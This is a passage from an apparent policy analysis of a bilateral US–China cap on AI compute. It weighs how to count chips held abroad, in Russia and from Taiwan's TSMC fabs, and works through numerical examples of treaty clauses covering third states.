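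China's promise would require it to give up little for now, because Huawei could not replace American suppliers in the Gulf at anything close to the planned scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

### Chinese compute in Southeast Asia

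If American companies' chips in Abu Dhabi count, Chinese companies' compute in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia should count too. That compute is difficult to count because Chinese companies mostly rent it. According to Mondaq, American guidance from May 2026 confirmed that a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates, including in Singapore, Malaysia and the Emirates. Renting the same chips from a local company was generally legal until Washington restricted it in November. Epoch AI therefore leaves foreign cloud compute out of its smuggling estimates.

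The known cases of Chinese developers using chips abroad are small compared with a national stock, and nobody has published a reliable total. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought. That is more than 5,000 H100-equivalents, about seven times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Earlier that year the Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained a model on 300 rented servers. Anyone monitoring internet traffic for a large transfer of training data would have missed them.

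The choice of attribution rule would affect the two countries unequally, because American companies abroad often own their chips while Chinese companies rent theirs. Suppose the United States has 12 million H100-equivalents at home and China has 4 million. Suppose also that American companies own and use 1.2 million in the Gulf, and Chinese companies rent 400,000 in Southeast Asia.

| Attribution rule | United States (millions) | China (millions) | Compute ratio |
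|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 12.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Owner | 13.2 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| User | 13.2 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

An ownership rule would count American-owned compute abroad but miss compute that Chinese companies use there without owning, so Beijing has reason to prefer it. Washington should want the rule to cover compute each side uses as well as what it owns, although this would add the chips that American companies rent from G42 and Humain to the American total. Neither side could reasonably ask for a user test in one region and an ownership test in the other.

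Chinese companies may come to own more compute abroad. Albergotti (2025), in *The biggest fear in the AI race*, reports that when President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, executives at American AI laboratories worried less about data centres in China than about ones Chinese companies might build elsewhere. They expected companies such as Alibaba to undercut American prices for running models. White House officials thought there would be too few chips for that, and planned to keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the best hardware. Under a cap, chips that Chinese companies owned abroad would at least be easier to count than chips they rented, because a rule based on ownership would cover them.

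### What China's draft export controls would change

Beijing may soon have its own controls on what Chinese companies do abroad. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

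A Chinese developer with a restricted model would need Beijing's permission to run it on rented chips in Malaysia, but not to serve Malaysian customers over the internet from a data centre in China. The controls would therefore encourage Chinese companies to serve foreign customers from home, where the chips count towards China under every attribution rule. But capacity at home would be scarce under a cap, so some companies would still have good reason to apply for permission to run models abroad.

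The draft doesn't appear to restrict renting foreign chips as such. A company might be able to train a new model abroad as long as it took no restricted technology with it, though cluster designs and training methods could make that hard. Open-weight models would be largely unaffected. So the controls would reduce Chinese compute abroad without capping it.

China's new export rules could also help with verification. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. Beijing would know about many foreign deployments that Washington has to infer from chip sales and customer records. A treaty could require China to declare the foreign data centres involved, and the United States to declare the ones its licensing records show. Each government could check the other's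 declarations against its own files. China's commerce ministry has said most AI technology will stay freely exportable, so China's records would have gaps.

### How much AI compute Russia has

Epoch AI's published shares leave about 18 per cent of AI compute since 2022 for all countries other than the United States and China. Russia's part of that is probably tiny. Public evidence gives a rough minimum:

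- **Older supercomputers.** The internet company Yandex said in 2021 that its three largest machines had about 3,800 Nvidia A100s, and the state bank Sber has a machine with more than 700. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so together they make up about 1,400 H100-equivalents.
- **Imports through India.** Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia in five months. Each holds eight AI chips. If they were H100s or similar, this one route supplied almost 9,000 H100-equivalents.

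These add up to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the older machines may have stopped working, and other imports have surely gone unreported. If the true figure were ten times higher, Russia would have had 100,000, which is less than 0.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and about a sixth of what Elon Musk's SpaceXAI used.

Russia can't easily make up the difference. Its factories make chips of a kind that industry leaders introduced about two decades ago. It can buy American chips through middlemen, as in the Indian case, but at a higher price and with little technical support. Renting has become harder because the November 2026 restrictions on overseas data centres also cover Russian customers. China is the obvious alternative supplier, but Huawei makes too few AI chips to meet Chinese demand.

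Some companies with Russian roots add nothing to Russia's total. Yandex's former parent sold its Russian business in 2024 and became Nebius, a cloud company with its headquarters in Amsterdam. Its data centres in Europe and the United States do not give Moscow access to compute. A treaty that classified companies by where they were founded would wrongly count those data centres as Russian.

### What Russia and China do together

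The documented AI cooperation between Russia and China is mostly research. On 1 January 2025 Reuters reported that President Putin had told his government and Sber to develop AI cooperation with China. The next month a senior Sber executive told Reuters that the bank planned joint projects with Chinese researchers. Neither report describes Chinese AI chips going to Russia or Chinese companies training models there.

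Research cooperation can still help Russia. Better training methods would let it do more with its 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and it can use open-weight Chinese models instead of training its own. But a cap on compute would count neither of these, and adding Russia's stock to China's would barely change the US–China ratio. Counting 100,000 Russian H100-equivalents in full would raise China's total from 4 million to 4.1 million and lower the ratio from 3:1 to 2.93:1.

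### Competitor, host or necessary signatory

Russia is not a serious competitor in compute. Even if it had 100,000 H100-equivalents and doubled them every year, it would need more than five years to reach a Chinese cap of 4 million and almost seven to reach an American cap of 12 million, according to the catch-up formula. Sustaining that growth under sanctions would be remarkable. A government that weighs relative gains by compute could leave Russia out without changing its answer.

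Russia makes more sense as a host for Chinese chips. It has land, gas and cold weather, and a bilateral cap would give American inspectors no right to enter. If the treaty counted chips only by location, China could put chips in Siberia to keep them outside its cap, as American companies might do in Abu Dhabi. Adding 1 million H100-equivalents there would change the real ratio of American to Chinese compute from 3:1 to 2.4:1.

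A large build-out of Chinese chips in Russia would be hard to hide. Europe 2031's figures imply that a million H100-equivalents of Chinese hardware would need about 3 gigawatts, nearly as much as all of China's AI compute used at the start of 2026. Satellite images would show the power lines and cooling equipment. China has plenty of electricity but a shortage of chips, so at present it has little reason to send chips to Russia, though a cap could change that. The simplest answer is to count Chinese-owned and Chinese-used chips towards China's total, wherever they are.

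Unlike a bilateral cap, a worldwide cap would need Russia's consent, because Russia can veto sanctions in the UN Security Council and has shown since 2022 that it can keep importing restricted technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty relies on the threat of sanctions to bring in some reluctant states, but that threat would have limited force against a country already under so many sanctions. Russia also has a large nuclear arsenal and might see a gap in military AI between itself and both capped powers as a danger.

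The evidence best supports treating Russia as a state whose consent a wider agreement needs. It has very few chips, so a limit would barely reduce its compute. It would probably ask for something in return for its consent, such as relief from sanctions, and its demands would depend much more on the war in Ukraine and relations with Europe than on anything in an AI treaty.

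## How to treat Taiwan's chip production

Europe, the Gulf states and Russia matter to a cap because of the AI chips they hold or could host. Taiwan holds few, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for most of the world's AI chips, so its output limits how fast every country's stock can grow. A bilateral cap therefore needs a rule for TSMC's production, including the chips that American companies would have bought without a cap.

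### Who makes AI chips

TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, has no chip factories, or fabs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90 per cent. A processor becomes an AI chip only after packaging, the step that connects it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Fabs need machines from a handful of countries. The scarcest are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns.

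| What AI chips require | Main suppliers | Governments with most control |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and other American companies | United States |
| Advanced processors | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, about 85%; Micron, 15% | South Korea, United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials and others | Japan, United States |

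The memory shares come from Goujon and colleagues.

TSMC is building a second base in Arizona at a planned cost of $265 billion, but only one fab there is producing chips so far, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The site's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was just over NT$40 billion, or about 3 per cent of TSMC's total, according to 何's *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* (2026). Some AI chips from Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

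New fabs take years to add much supply. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025 and planned to start moving equipment into it in the last quarter of 2026. TSMC aims for volume production there in the second half of 2027. The third fab should follow by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date, and its first Arizona packaging plant is in early construction. For the next few years, the United States will still depend on Taiwan for most of its AI chips.

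China depends on Taiwan much less, because US controls have already cut Chinese AI chip designers off from foreign fabs. Its own capacity is small. Goujon and colleagues estimate that TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than 7 nanometres is more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. They think China could make enough processors for 1.2 million Huawei AI chips in 2027 if yields are poor and a quarter of its 7-nanometre capacity goes to AI, or for more than 6 million if half does and the yield is 50 per cent.

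The number of finished chips may be much lower, because the United States bans sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. ChangXin Memory Technologies, the main Chinese alternative, planned to begin mass production of one type of this memory in 2026, but Goujon and colleagues thought it had not yet shown that it could.

### Where the unsold chips would go

Suppose the United States has 70 units of compute, China has 15 and all other countries have 15, and the world produces 100 new units a year. Without a cap, the United States buys 70 of the new units, China buys 5 and other countries buy 25. If a chip lasts three and a half years, the United States needs 20 new units a year to keep its stock at 70. Capping its stock at that level would therefore free 50 units a year. If other countries bought them all, their yearly purchases would triple to 75.

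Outsiders need about 4 units a year to replace chips that wear out, and the rest adds to their stock:

| What outsiders can buy | Units a year | Their stock after one year | Months to match the US stock of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as before the cap | 25 | 36 | 31 |
| That plus half the freed chips | 50 | 61 | 14 |
| That plus all the freed chips | 75 | 86 | 9 |
| Replacements only | 4 | 15 | Never |

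The earlier catch-up formula takes an outsider's doubling time as given, but under a cap that time would depend heavily on who got the freed chips.

The table adds all outsiders together, and a single country would take longer. If outsiders bought all the freed chips, a country with a fifth of the group's stock and a fifth of its purchases would start with 3 units and buy 15 a year. It would pass China's limit in about 10 months. At that rate it would never reach the American limit, because 15 units a year can sustain a stock of only 52.5 units when chips last three and a half years.

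Outsiders might not be able to use 75 units a year. They would need enough money, electricity and data centres for three times as many chips, and construction in much of Europe is slow. But prices would probably fall as sellers looked for new customers. TSMC could also postpone new fabs or make more phone processors instead of AI chips, since some of the same production processes suit both.

It would be reluctant to do either. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief financial officer reported that revenue had risen 12 per cent in one quarter on strong demand for its most advanced processes. The company expects revenue to grow by slightly more than 40 per cent in 2026 and plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). A company that had just spent so much on new capacity would try hard to find buyers for its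 output.

### Limiting production or refusing to sell

The United States and China could prevent this diversion by limiting production. The MIRI draft would let them set a ceiling on the world's yearly output of AI chips. In the example, they could cut output from 100 units to 50. The United States could then buy its 20 units, China its 5 and outsiders the same 25 as before, but AI chipmakers would lose half their sales.

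A stricter approach is to refuse to supply countries outside the agreement. The MIRI draft includes a presumption against selling them AI chips or chipmaking equipment. It would also halt AI chip production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor. Non-members could still rent chips in members' data centres, where inspectors would check how the chips were used.

If the outsiders got no new chips except those they smuggled in or made themselves, their 15 units would wear out in three and a half years. China could not supply replacements at its present scale of production. If it made 4 of the world's 100 units a year, it would need all 4 to maintain its own stock.

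Refusing to sell chips to outsiders suits an agreement that any country can join. Under a bilateral cap, every other country is an outsider, so the same rule would cut off Germany and Japan along with any country trying to race ahead. Keeping sales to outsiders at their pre-cap level would be less hostile, and an outside stock that began at 15 units would still take 31 months to reach 70.

### Who would have to agree, and what they would want

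Washington could do a lot without other governments' consent, because American companies design most AI chips and already need licences to export advanced ones to many countries. But a third state could pay TSMC to make a chip of its own design. To stop that, Taiwan would have to turn down the order or South Korea would have to withhold the memory the chip needs, unless Washington extended its export rules to cover the order. A third state that wanted its own fabs would need Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines. Building a fab takes years, so controls on those machines would matter most if the cap were meant to last a decade.

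These governments would want something in return. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises the *AI 2040* scenario for treating them as peripheral to a US–China agreement. He expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to bargain over sovereignty, access to technology, exemptions, security guarantees and a share of the industry's profits.

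Their likely demands would differ. South Korea might want guaranteed purchases for its memory makers. The Netherlands and Japan might ask Washington to relax its controls on equipment sales to China, since China would now be a partner in the cap. That would compensate ASML and Tokyo Electron, but it would also help China build fabs that would remain if the agreement ended. For this reason, the MIRI draft would require both the United States and China to approve each transfer of AI chipmaking equipment.

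Washington could apply pressure instead of offering compensation. Goujon and colleagues describe a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, that would force the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing certain machines already in Chinese fabs. They warn that China could retaliate by restricting tungsten, molybdenum or the magnets that equipment makers need. Beijing could use its control of these materials to disrupt a policy of refusal that it opposed, or to help enforce one that it supported.

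### Whose territory Taiwan is

A rule that counts chips by location has to define each party's territory. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China, but Taiwan has its own elected government, with which the United States has only unofficial relations. If the treaty limited chips "in China", the parties would have to decide whether that included Taiwan. If it listed Taiwan among the third states, Beijing would probably refuse to sign.

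Taiwan's small stock of working AI chips would make little difference to the count, but chips awaiting export could matter. If finished chips stayed in Taiwan for two weeks before shipping, an output of 100 units a year would leave almost 4 units on the island at any time. Counting them as Chinese would use about a quarter of China's limit of 15. Beijing would not want to use that much of its allowance on chips that belonged to American companies, but it could hardly argue that they were outside China.

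The parties can avoid most of this by counting chips only after installation and assigning them by owner and user. They could also list the fabs to be monitored by company and site, without saying which country they are in. Trade offers a precedent for such careful wording, since Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory" when China was already a member.

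### The nuclear precedent

MIRI proposes that Taiwan follow the agreement without signing it. Taiwan would declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections, much as it does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Official records confirm the inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and its *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) lists the countries it inspects under an extra set of measures, the Additional Protocol. According to a footnote, the agency also applies these measures "for Taiwan, China", and its relations with the authorities there are "non-governmental". The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements and again puts Taiwan in a footnote. Another footnote states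 that the wording expresses no opinion on any territory's legal status.

The inspections rest on an agreement between the IAEA, the United States and the Republic of China, as Taiwan's government calls itself. The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) sets out how it works:

1. The IAEA keeps an inventory of the nuclear material, equipment and facilities that the United States has supplied, along with material that Taiwan produces with them.
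2. The two governments jointly report each new transfer, normally within two weeks of its arrival. The IAEA has 30 days to list the item or explain that it cannot inspect it.
3. While an item is on Taiwan's list, the United States suspends its own right to inspect it.
4. If the IAEA can no longer ensure that an item has no military use, the item comes off the list and the American right revives.
5. Taiwan may send a listed item to a third country only if acceptable safeguards will apply there.

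The last rule would be especially useful for chips. Taiwan could let TSMC export AI chips only to monitored data centres, so inspectors could follow each chip from the fab to its user. The rule on reviving American inspections would be harder to copy. Beijing would want the same right for its own inspectors, and Taipei would be very unlikely to grant it.

The precedent is weaker than the MIRI draft suggests, because it began when Taiwan's government still represented China internationally. The IAEA's board approved the agreement in February 1971. That October, the United Nations recognised Beijing's representatives as China's only legitimate ones, and Taiwan left the IAEA the same year. The agency therefore only had to continue an existing arrangement, not negotiate a new one with a government it no longer recognised. The draft also wrongly suggests that Taiwan never signed the NPT. Its government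 signed the treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970.

A better precedent came in 1998, when Taiwan agreed to the Additional Protocol's measures by exchanging letters with the IAEA. Taiwan did this much earlier than most IAEA members, according to *IAEA*, a page from its nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission. The regulator has also kept a nuclear expert at Taiwan's office in Austria since 1995 to help with IAEA cooperation. Taiwan could accept chip inspections through a similar exchange of letters, without signing a treaty with Beijing.

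Inspections did not stop Taiwan from secretly pursuing nuclear weapons, and the United States forced it to end the programme in 1988. A chip agreement might likewise depend on American pressure as well as inspections. The United States would now be applying that pressure as the main customer for Taiwan's AI chips, rather than as a supplier, as it was for the nuclear programme.

### Whether Beijing, Taipei and Washington could accept it

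Beijing has accepted separate nuclear inspections of Taiwan for decades. An IAEA fact sheet shows that China's own safeguards agreement came into force in 1989, and the agency continued to inspect Taiwan under an older agreement. Beijing could probably accept a similar arrangement for chips if the arrangement used the name "Taiwan, China" and kept relations with Taipei non-governmental. Beijing would also learn more about where TSMC's chips went.

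The exact wording used for Taiwan would matter. In 1977, after an IAEA report referred to "China, Republic of", the United Nations' *Nota del Secretario General* drew attention to an official note on who represented China. Beijing might also want to sign for Taiwan, which would turn a technical arrangement into a statement about sovereignty.

Taipei would find chip inspections much harder to accept than nuclear ones. Inspectors could see valuable trade secrets, and a production limit would restrict Taiwan's most important industry. Taiwan would also be opening its fabs to an inspectorate that Beijing could block or help direct. The IAEA answers to a board of 35 countries, but MIRI's technical body would answer to a council that initially had only the United States and China as members, each with a veto.

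Taipei would probably ask for a security guarantee, compensation and a say in how inspections are conducted. Its supporters abroad might ask for full membership. Defense One (2020) published an American argument for admitting Taiwan to the IAEA, and a similar demand in these negotiations could easily end the talks with Beijing.

Less intrusive inspections might help. The INF Treaty let inspectors monitor vehicles leaving certain missile plants without entering the plants. MIRI points out that a chip's function is harder to judge from the outside, but AI chips can be identified by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could therefore count AI chips as they left the packaging plants, without seeing how TSMC made the processors.

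**Washington** could most easily accept the nuclear formula, since it is already a party to the original agreement. But it would not want Chinese inspectors near TSMC's most advanced processes, and Congress might object to any text that seemed to endorse Beijing's claim to Taiwan. If Washington, Beijing and Taipei could not agree, Washington could promise to control exports of American-designed chips and give Beijing its licensing records. This would not require Taiwan's signature, but Beijing would have to trust the records.

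### How each side would count the fabs

Beijing could point to Rhodium's G7+, which includes Taiwan, and argue that TSMC's output is an American asset even when the cap prevents American companies from buying it. In the earlier example, if the cap collapsed and American purchases returned to 70 units a year, the US stock would rise from 70 to 120 within a year. If China could still obtain only about 5 units a year, its stock would stay close to 15, and the ratio of US to Chinese compute would rise from 4.7 to 8.

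A useful way to measure this advantage would be to estimate how much compute each side could add in the first year after the agreement ended. Adding TSMC to the American stock would not measure it properly, because a fab produces a flow of new chips and the cap limits a stock. With that estimate, Beijing could ask for a limit on production or a long notice period for withdrawal. TSMC's growth would weaken a fixed limit on stocks even if every chip went to buyers outside the agreement, because the United States might be able to buy that output later.

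American planners also have to consider that a blockade or war could stop the fabs. If they stopped for a year under the cap, the United States could lose all 20 of its replacement units, and its stock would fall from 70 to 50. China's stock would remain at about 15 if it made 4 units a year itself, so the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from 4.7 to about 3.4. The actual change would probably be smaller, since Americans could buy some chips from other fabs and keep old ones running longer. A war might also damage Chinese production, but China has less compute to lose because it already gets so little from TSMC.

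A cap would reduce what Beijing could gain from a stoppage. In a year's stoppage, the United States would lose 20 units of purchases under the cap, compared with 70 without it. This difference would be at most a minor consideration in a decision about war, which would depend far more on politics and military strength. Taipei might not be reassured, because many Taiwanese see the world's need for their chips as a reason for other countries to defend them. Both a cap on production and the new plants in Arizona would reduce that need.

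*AI 2040* proposes deliberately leaving each side's data centres vulnerable so that neither would dare break the agreement. Friedman objects that vulnerable assets can tempt a government to seize or sabotage them, particularly during a false alarm. TSMC's fabs are already vulnerable because of their location, so a treaty should not give either side a new reason to attack them, for example by letting one party raise its limit whenever production in Taiwan stops.

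Treating Taiwan's fabs as a shared supply has the best chance of satisfying both governments. Neither party would count them in its own stock, and both would receive the same figures on how many AI chips left the packaging plants and where they went. Each chip would count towards a party only when that party's companies owned or used it. This would also make smuggling easier to measure, because inspectors could compare the chips that TSMC shipped with the chips that data centres declared. They would need similar counts in Arizona and at Chinese fabs, because figures from Taiwan alone would become less complete each time a new fab opened elsewhere.

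## How to write and test the third-state clauses

Both parties could use counts from chip plants to track how quickly other countries' stocks were growing, but the treaty would still have to specify what happens next. It might require one party to retire chips, allow the other to add some, or require suppliers to stop selling. Several published proposals deal with outsiders, but most were designed for a limit on training runs or a worldwide agreement, not a bilateral cap on stocks.

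### What existing proposals do about outsiders

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the strictest rules. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. Members would need authorisation and tracking to sell outsiders even ordinary advanced chips, such as phone processors. Each member would declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. A retired chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so members could not modernise by selling old chips abroad.

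Members would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in non-member countries. In a post defending the draft, MIRI describes escalating measures, from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware. It also explains that a country with few chips could weaken the agreement by hiring researchers from member countries, hosting projects that a member wanted to hide, or letting its companies undercut rivals that bear the costs of compliance. MIRI would therefore go beyond a cap on chips by banning imports of AI services from non-members and making it illegal for members' researchers to assist banned work anywhere.

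*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a milder condition, under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Germany or Japan might meet that condition without accepting any ceiling on its compute. The rule could make chips in third states less dangerous, but it would not limit their number.

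In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit. The project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

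In Alexander's account, other countries join later and follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but they have almost no vote. He thinks the plan could work without them because no other country can do much with AI. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), the source of the bridge-power plan, says that Europe and other bridge powers could probably pool enough compute to produce frontier models within a few years, although keeping up with the frontier would take much more investment.

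Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, gives other countries a larger role. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says the agreement would ultimately include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each would regulate its own companies, and all could verify what the others were doing. He also wants other countries to catch up with the frontier. Growth outside the United States and China is therefore welcome if it happens in the open, and Plan A does not need a clause to offset it. A bilateral cap needs such a clause because the countries outside it have made no commitments.

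Finke's agreement between the NATO countries and China relies on a right to leave at four months' notice. The notice period is based on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. It also depends on the assumptions that the limit on training is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run, and that the signatories cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth.

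A treaty could make that growth easier to predict. If inspectors tracked chips from the packaging plants, the parties would learn of a purchase before construction began and could allow a longer notice period. But they would need a shorter one if sites became quicker to build. A four-month notice period is already fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. An outsider that doubles its stock every year would grow by 26 per cent in four months. MIRI's draft is much stricter about leaving. A departing member would spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, and other members could still act against it if it then raced to build superintelligence.

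Countries might be able to leave a treaty even if it has no withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks this could apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. But a clause on outsiders would weaken that argument, because it would show that the parties foresaw outsiders' growth. A treaty with such a clause should therefore also include an explicit right to withdraw.

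Supply has received less attention than inspections. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds export controls on AI chips in three and limits on chip production in two. It lists only the MIRI draft as restricting outsiders' access to cloud computing, and even that draft mentions a complete ban only as a possible further step.

### Friedman's objection

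Friedman's complaint that Plan A sidelines third parties is not only about the governments that control chip production. He calls third parties "constitutive of the problem" and also lists the European Union, cloud providers, equipment manufacturers and the governments that host data centres. Each has its own interests and something to withhold. In his view, the scenario's claim that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy" assumes these conflicts away. For example, Plan A puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, which he says treats the two countries merely as convenient locations.

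He also doubts the timetable. In the scenario, nearly all of the world's AI compute is accounted for in about three years, but according to the project's own assessment, much of the verification work has not started or is behind schedule.

The AI Futures Project does not appear to have answered Friedman directly. Kokotajlo accepts part of the point when he says that supplier countries would eventually join, but they would have to cooperate from the first day, when the two governments took control of new chips. Alexander answers that the chip factories are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Washington has a lot of influence over Taiwan and South Korea, but it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule after friendly governments protested, so it may have less control over supplier countries than he thinks.

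One of the scenario's authors came closer to a reply when responding to another critique. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks how the United States and China would settle disagreements, and whether either would let other nations cast the deciding vote. The author answered that nations would "just have to muddle through", and that even this loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on the status quo. That answer is reasonable as a defence of a scenario, but it would not persuade a supplier. Before South Korea told its memory makers to refuse an order, it would want to know what it would get in return and who would decide when the restriction ended.

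Friedman instead proposes starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and reversible concessions. For outsiders, that might mean a two-year limit on chip sales that lapses unless the suppliers agree to renew it.

### Four clauses on one case

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute, China has 60 and countries aligned with the United States have 30. If all the aligned countries' compute is available to Washington, the American side has 130 units, or 2.2 times China's stock, and the total is 190. The aligned countries then double their stock every year for two years, to 120. The table shows the result if the treaty says nothing about them, and under three clauses that it might contain:

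| Clause | United States | China | Aligned countries | Ratio of the US side to China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 100 | 60 | 30 | 2.2 | 190 |
| No clause | 100 | 60 | 120 | 3.7 | 280 |
| Bloc ceiling of 130 | 10 | 60 | 120 | 2.2 | 190 |
| Escalator for China | 100 | 108 | 120 | 2.0 | 328 |
| Supply denial | 100 | 60 | 30 | 2.2 | 190 |

#### No clause

If the treaty has no clause on third states, the ratio rises to 3.7 without anyone breaking the treaty, and China's only remedy would be to leave. This result depends heavily on which side the third states are on. If they were aligned with China, the ratio of American compute to the Chinese side's would fall from 1.1 to 0.6. If they were aligned with neither party, the US–China ratio would stay at 1.7, but the third states together would have more compute than either party.

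This open growth matters far more than the chips Plan A's auditors might miss. In a world with 190 units, the missed 1.5 per cent would be about 3 units, whereas the aligned countries openly add 90.

The clearest sign of trouble is the outside stock passing China's 60 units, which happens after 12 months in this example. It passes the American 100 units after 21 months. Project announcements give an earlier but less reliable warning. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects from a Washington think tank, counted more new infrastructure plans between January and March 2026 than in all of 2024, but it also found a large gap between what governments intend and what they do. Over 80 per cent of the investment it tracked was in the Middle East and East Asia. Analysts should use announcements to decide where to look, and chip imports to measure growth.

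#### A bloc ceiling

A bloc ceiling might read: "The compute of the United States and the states listed in the annex shall not exceed 130 units in total." When the aligned countries listed in the annex reached 60 units, the United States could have no more than 70, and when they reached 120, it could have no more than 10. About six weeks later, the aligned countries alone would exceed the ceiling.

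No American government would tolerate this for long. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), and they would resist retiring nine tenths of their chips. Washington would instead stop its allies from buying chips, so a bloc ceiling is in practice an American promise to restrain other countries.

A lower availability weight would make the clause easier for Washington to accept but less effective. At a weight of 0.2, the ceiling would be 106 and the United States would have to cut its own compute only to 82. But the total would rise to 262, and if all the allied compute turned out to be available to Washington, China would face a ratio of 3.4.

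The ceiling is failing if allied countries add chips faster than the United States retires them, or if Washington starts asking to remove countries from the annex. Quarterly registers would show the first problem, as long as they came with certificates of destruction for retired chips. Without the certificates, the United States could sell its 90 retired units to countries outside the annex. The bloc's count would still be 130, but the total would be 280, the same as with no clause.

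#### An escalator

An escalator for China might read: "For each unit by which the annex states' compute exceeds 40, China may add 0.6 units." If those states had 120 units, the excess would be 80, so China could add 48.

Small changes in the wording can change how much computing power China may add. If the clause instead referred to "each unit of growth above 40", American lawyers could argue that it applied only after the aligned countries had added 40 units to their original 30. China could then add 30 units instead of 48, and the ratio would be 2.4.

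The rate that keeps the ratio of the American side's computing power to China's steady is 60/130, or about 0.46, because China is comparing itself with the whole American side. A rate of 0.6 looks natural because China has 60 units for every 100 American ones, but that comparison leaves out the aligned countries. At 0.6, the ratio first rises to 2.3, because China gets nothing until the aligned countries pass 40 units. It returns to 2.2 when they reach about 73, then keeps falling towards 1.7. Past the trigger, every new allied chip improves China's relative position, so Beijing would have little reason to help slow the aligned countries down. With a rate of 0.46, the ratio would end at 2.3 and the total at 317.

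China's factories could not produce 48 extra units in two years at anything like their present scale, so the clause would help Beijing little unless the United States also agreed to license chip sales to China. If China couldn't add any chips, the ratio would be 3.7 despite the clause.

Washington would probably want a matching right, like the one in the 1930 naval treaty. China's increase from 60 to 108 is 80 per cent. If the United States also grew by 80 per cent, to 180, the ratio would rise to 2.8 and the total to 408.

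The trigger may be hard to measure. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies and attributes another 1.1 million to China. Smaller companies and unknown owners hold the remaining 3.4 million or so, or 17 per cent. In this example, a million chips with unknown owners would equal about 9 units, almost the whole distance from the starting stock of 30 to the trigger of 40. The parties would have to agree on the outsiders' starting stock before they signed, and put the trigger far enough above it that a counting error could not activate it.

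They would also have to allow for growth between counts. A stock that doubles every year grows by 19 per cent in 90 days, so the aligned countries could hold just under 40 units at one count and 47 by the next.

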